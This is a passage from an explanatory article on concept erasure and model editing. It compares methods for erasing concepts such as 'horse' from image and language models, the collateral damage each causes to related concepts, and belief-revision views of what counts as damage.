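Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties along with entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, because masked training concentrates biology in a few heads and neurons, and unlearning may have done less harm to the separated models for that reason. The researchers didn't give the unlearning methods the locations of the reserved parts, but gradient methods tend to change whichever weights matter most for the text. The study also used only one model per level of separation and measured distances in the final layer, whereas RMU edited layers 5 to 7.

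The experiment still rules out differences in the data and unlearning method, which had confounded earlier evidence, so entanglement is a probable cause of the damage. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for a concept such as golf in a model that wasn't trained to keep that concept separate.

### Erasing "horse" from an image model

The damage is easy to see in image models. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion first turns the prompt into vectors. It then starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, and at every step its cross-attention layers use these vectors to determine what the picture should contain. Words other than an object's name can also make the object appear. Given the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack", the model will probably draw a horse.

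Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with thirteen methods. They used a classifier to check pictures from prompts naming the erased concept, pictures from indirect prompts such as the one about the jockey, and pictures of neighboring concepts such as the donkey. The table shows percentages for some of the methods, averaged over the five erased concepts.

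| Method | Concept absent when named | Concept returns through indirect prompts | Neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |

STEREO searches for word vectors that bring the concept back, then suppresses all the directions they span. It erased horses almost completely but also visibly degraded donkeys and zebras. SEOT, which changes the prompt's vectors while the model runs, left most related concepts intact, but about a quarter of the indirect prompts still produced the erased concept. The damage was mostly to concepts close in meaning to the erased one. Even STEREO kept 70.8% of unrelated concepts, and several other methods kept more than 95%.

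No method removed the named concept more than 90% of the time and kept more than 80% of the neighbors. Wang and colleagues argue that no method could avoid such a trade-off entirely. They describe each concept as a region containing the internal vectors of prompts that produce it, and measure entanglement as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_{\text{target}} \cap \bigcup R_{\text{other}}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_{\text{target}})}$$

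In practice they estimate $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. A target vector counts as shared if it lies as close to some neighbor's vector as two typical target vectors lie to each other. This gives 0.81 for the horse and 0.27 for the castle. Their theorem then states that

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, $\gamma$ is the average distance by which the edit moves the vectors of other concepts, and $L$ limits how fast the content of a picture can change as its vector moves.

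The theorem concerns changes in vectors, which may not show up in pictures. $L$ sets only an upper limit on how much a picture changes when its vector moves, so a donkey's vector could move a long way while the donkey still looks like a donkey. The proof also needs a further regularity assumption to go from an overlap with the horse's region to an average over all the other concepts, most of which are nothing like horses.

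The experiments suggest that much of the damage is avoidable. SLD erased the concepts about as thoroughly as STEREO did but preserved more than three times as many related concepts. UCE preserved slightly more related concepts than SEOT, and the erased concept returned less than half as often.

### Some of the neighbors are horses

Wang and colleagues also report that STEREO did more damage when the overlap was larger. They chose the neighbors automatically, by how close each candidate's vectors were to the target's, and many of the neighbors are members of the erased concept.

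| Erased concept | Overlap $\kappa$ | Neighbors | Kinds of the erased concept | Neighbors kept by STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 5 of 5 | 1.81 |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 3 of 5 | 13.75 |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 4 of 7 | 14.71 |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 1 of 5 | 27.60 |
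| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0 of 6 | 31.96 |

A model that can no longer draw dogs shouldn't draw labradors either, so the score of 1.81 is close to what a perfect erasure would produce. The share of neighbors that are members predicts STEREO's ranking as well as the overlap does. (The count treats "cub" as a separate concept, since lions have cubs too.)

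If STEREO removed every member completely and each neighbor counts equally, the remaining neighbors would have kept about 34% of their original score for bears, horses and cats, and 32% for castles. The whole trend might therefore come from correct removals, but this is only arithmetic on averages, and confirming it would require scores for each neighbor. Even so, if each neighbor counts equally, donkeys, zebras and mules can't have kept more than about 34% on average, so STEREO also badly damaged concepts it should have preserved.

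Other results are harder to explain by membership alone. When Wang and colleagues added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, the neighbor score averaged over four methods still fell steadily as overlap rose, though only from 65.0 to 58.8. Erasing dogs, cats or castles from FLUX, a newer image model with a different design, preserved 36% to 41% of the neighbors and at least 95% of the unrelated concepts. FLUX's text encoder showed no measurable overlap between any of the five targets and other concepts. The sharing must partly arise inside the network that generates the image, so a better text encoder alone won't prevent the damage.

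### How parent and child concepts share directions

Horses and donkeys share a parent category, and language models seem to represent such families in an orderly way. Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in the vectors a model uses to choose its output words, the direction for a parent category is at right angles to the directions that distinguish its children. Sakata and colleagues, whose method for moving Tokyo to France came up earlier, build on this finding.

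An invented example with three numbers shows why this matters for erasure. Let the first number stand for "equine", the second for what is special about horses and the third for what is special about donkeys:

$$\text{horse} = (1, 1, 0), \qquad \text{donkey} = (1, 0, 1)$$

If an engineer removes the whole horse direction from the model's vectors, the donkey vector becomes $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and loses half of its equine component. If the engineer removes only the second number, the donkey vector doesn't change, but the horse vector becomes $(1, 0, 0)$, which represents a generic equine. The model might still identify the animal as a horse if the context includes enough clues, such as a jockey and a racetrack. To prevent this, the engineer has to remove some of what the two animals share.

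Sakata and colleagues extended the analysis to the middle layers and to names of several tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries, their edits worked best when they used only 150 to 250 dimensions. Each of the five domains they studied (places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics) had a largely separate set of dimensions, although the arrangement within each set was similar. A map learned from one domain could often identify parents in another, but it was much worse at changing the model's answers there. Editing the concept of one animal may therefore be more likely to disturb other animals than cities, which fits the pattern in the image models, but Sakata and colleagues didn't measure this kind of damage.

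The geometry is also an imperfect guide to what a model uses. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could identify an organism's parent category from its vector 80% of the time, but edits along the same directions changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. Their trees also give each item only one parent, but a horse is a mammal, a farm animal and a means of transport. Its association with jockeys doesn't fit into the tree.

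### Measuring how far an edit spreads

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, propose a measure that doesn't require anyone to list the neighbors first. They train a sparse autoencoder on the output of one weight matrix, edit the matrix, and compare the features before and after:

$$\text{localization} = \frac{\text{change in the target features}}{\text{change in all other features}}$$

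Because the score also depends on the strength of the edit, it is divided by the score of an edit that removes the same number of randomly chosen components. A result above 1 means that the edit is more specific to its target than the random edit.

One method splits a weight matrix into thousands of small pieces, $u_c v_c^{\top}$. Each piece reads from the direction $v_c$, writes in the direction $u_c$, and is active only when a matching feature is present. For one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as a random edit, and 11.1 times with several target features at once. VPD, an earlier way of splitting the matrix, scored 0.9 and 0.8, no better than a random edit.

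The unadjusted score for a single feature was only 0.053, so features outside the target accounted for most of the measured change. Cao and colleagues also tested just one matrix in each of three models, and the features of that matrix's output don't show what happens to the model's answers. A further difficulty for erasure is that if an engineer removes "horse", the measure penalises changes to "mare" and "teapot" in the same way.

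### Which changes are damage?

A mule is the offspring of a donkey and a horse, so a model that has lost the concept of a horse can't fully keep the concept of a mule. Some philosophers hold that all concepts get their content from their relations to others, a view known as holism. In its most extreme form, holism makes a perfectly local edit impossible, since changing one concept alters every other. A more moderate view is that only some relations define a concept. For example, having a horse for a parent is part of being a mule, but carrying soldiers isn't part of being a horse. On this view, an engineer has to decide which relations are defining before calling a change to a related concept damage.

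In a 2024 paper on the foundations of model editing, Hase and colleagues treat editing as belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. In the classical theory, a person who has to give up some beliefs should choose those with "as little explanatory power and overall informational value as possible". Philosophers have proposed many ways to apply this rule, but none is generally accepted.

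Erasure resembles what belief revision theory calls contraction, which is giving up a belief without replacing it. Suppose a model has to forget that horses have manes, but it still knows that Bella is a horse and that she and all her relatives have the manes typical of their species. The forgotten fact follows from these two beliefs, so the model must also give up at least one of them, though logic doesn't determine which. If it kept both, anyone who asked the right questions could still recover the fact.

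Many consequences are also a matter of degree. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that an animal is a vertebrate after all should change how likely one thinks it is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right amount also depends on prior beliefs, so two models could respond differently to the same edit and both be reasonable. An answer key shared by all models can't account for this. Powell and colleagues could score consistency and invariance for a Labrador that becomes a cat only because they had fixed the properties of cats and dogs in advance.

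The more central a belief is, the harder it is to say what else should change with it. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Erasing "horse" raises similar questions about how farming, war and travel would have developed without horses, and nobody can write a complete set of correct answers.

Who should decide which related concepts an edit may change depends partly on what a language model is. Hase and colleagues ask whether models are more like agents, which keep their own beliefs consistent, or like databases, which store whatever people put in them. If a model is like a database, its owner can decide based on what the model is for. The maker of a chatbot for children might accept that erasing the concept of guns also removes starting pistols, while the owner of a sports website would call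 that damage. If a model is like an agent, its earlier beliefs and the new evidence determine what it should conclude, and an engineer can only check how well it reasoned.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial case in which they could check whether a model's related beliefs change correctly after an edit. They trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that every related statement should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so its other beliefs didn't change as they should have. No one can calculate these exact probabilities for models trained on ordinary text.

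For erasure, a model trained without the concept could serve as a similar standard. Wybitul and colleagues used a model trained without biology articles to decide when to stop unlearning, but not to judge the effect on medicine. Such a model would probably also be worse at medicine, and only a loss beyond that would count as damage. This standard still depends on which articles are labeled as biology. In their experiment, an automatic classifier assigned the labels, and the medical articles that stayed in the training data probably contained a good deal of biology. A broader label would have removed some of those articles too, and a larger loss in medicine would have counted as correct.
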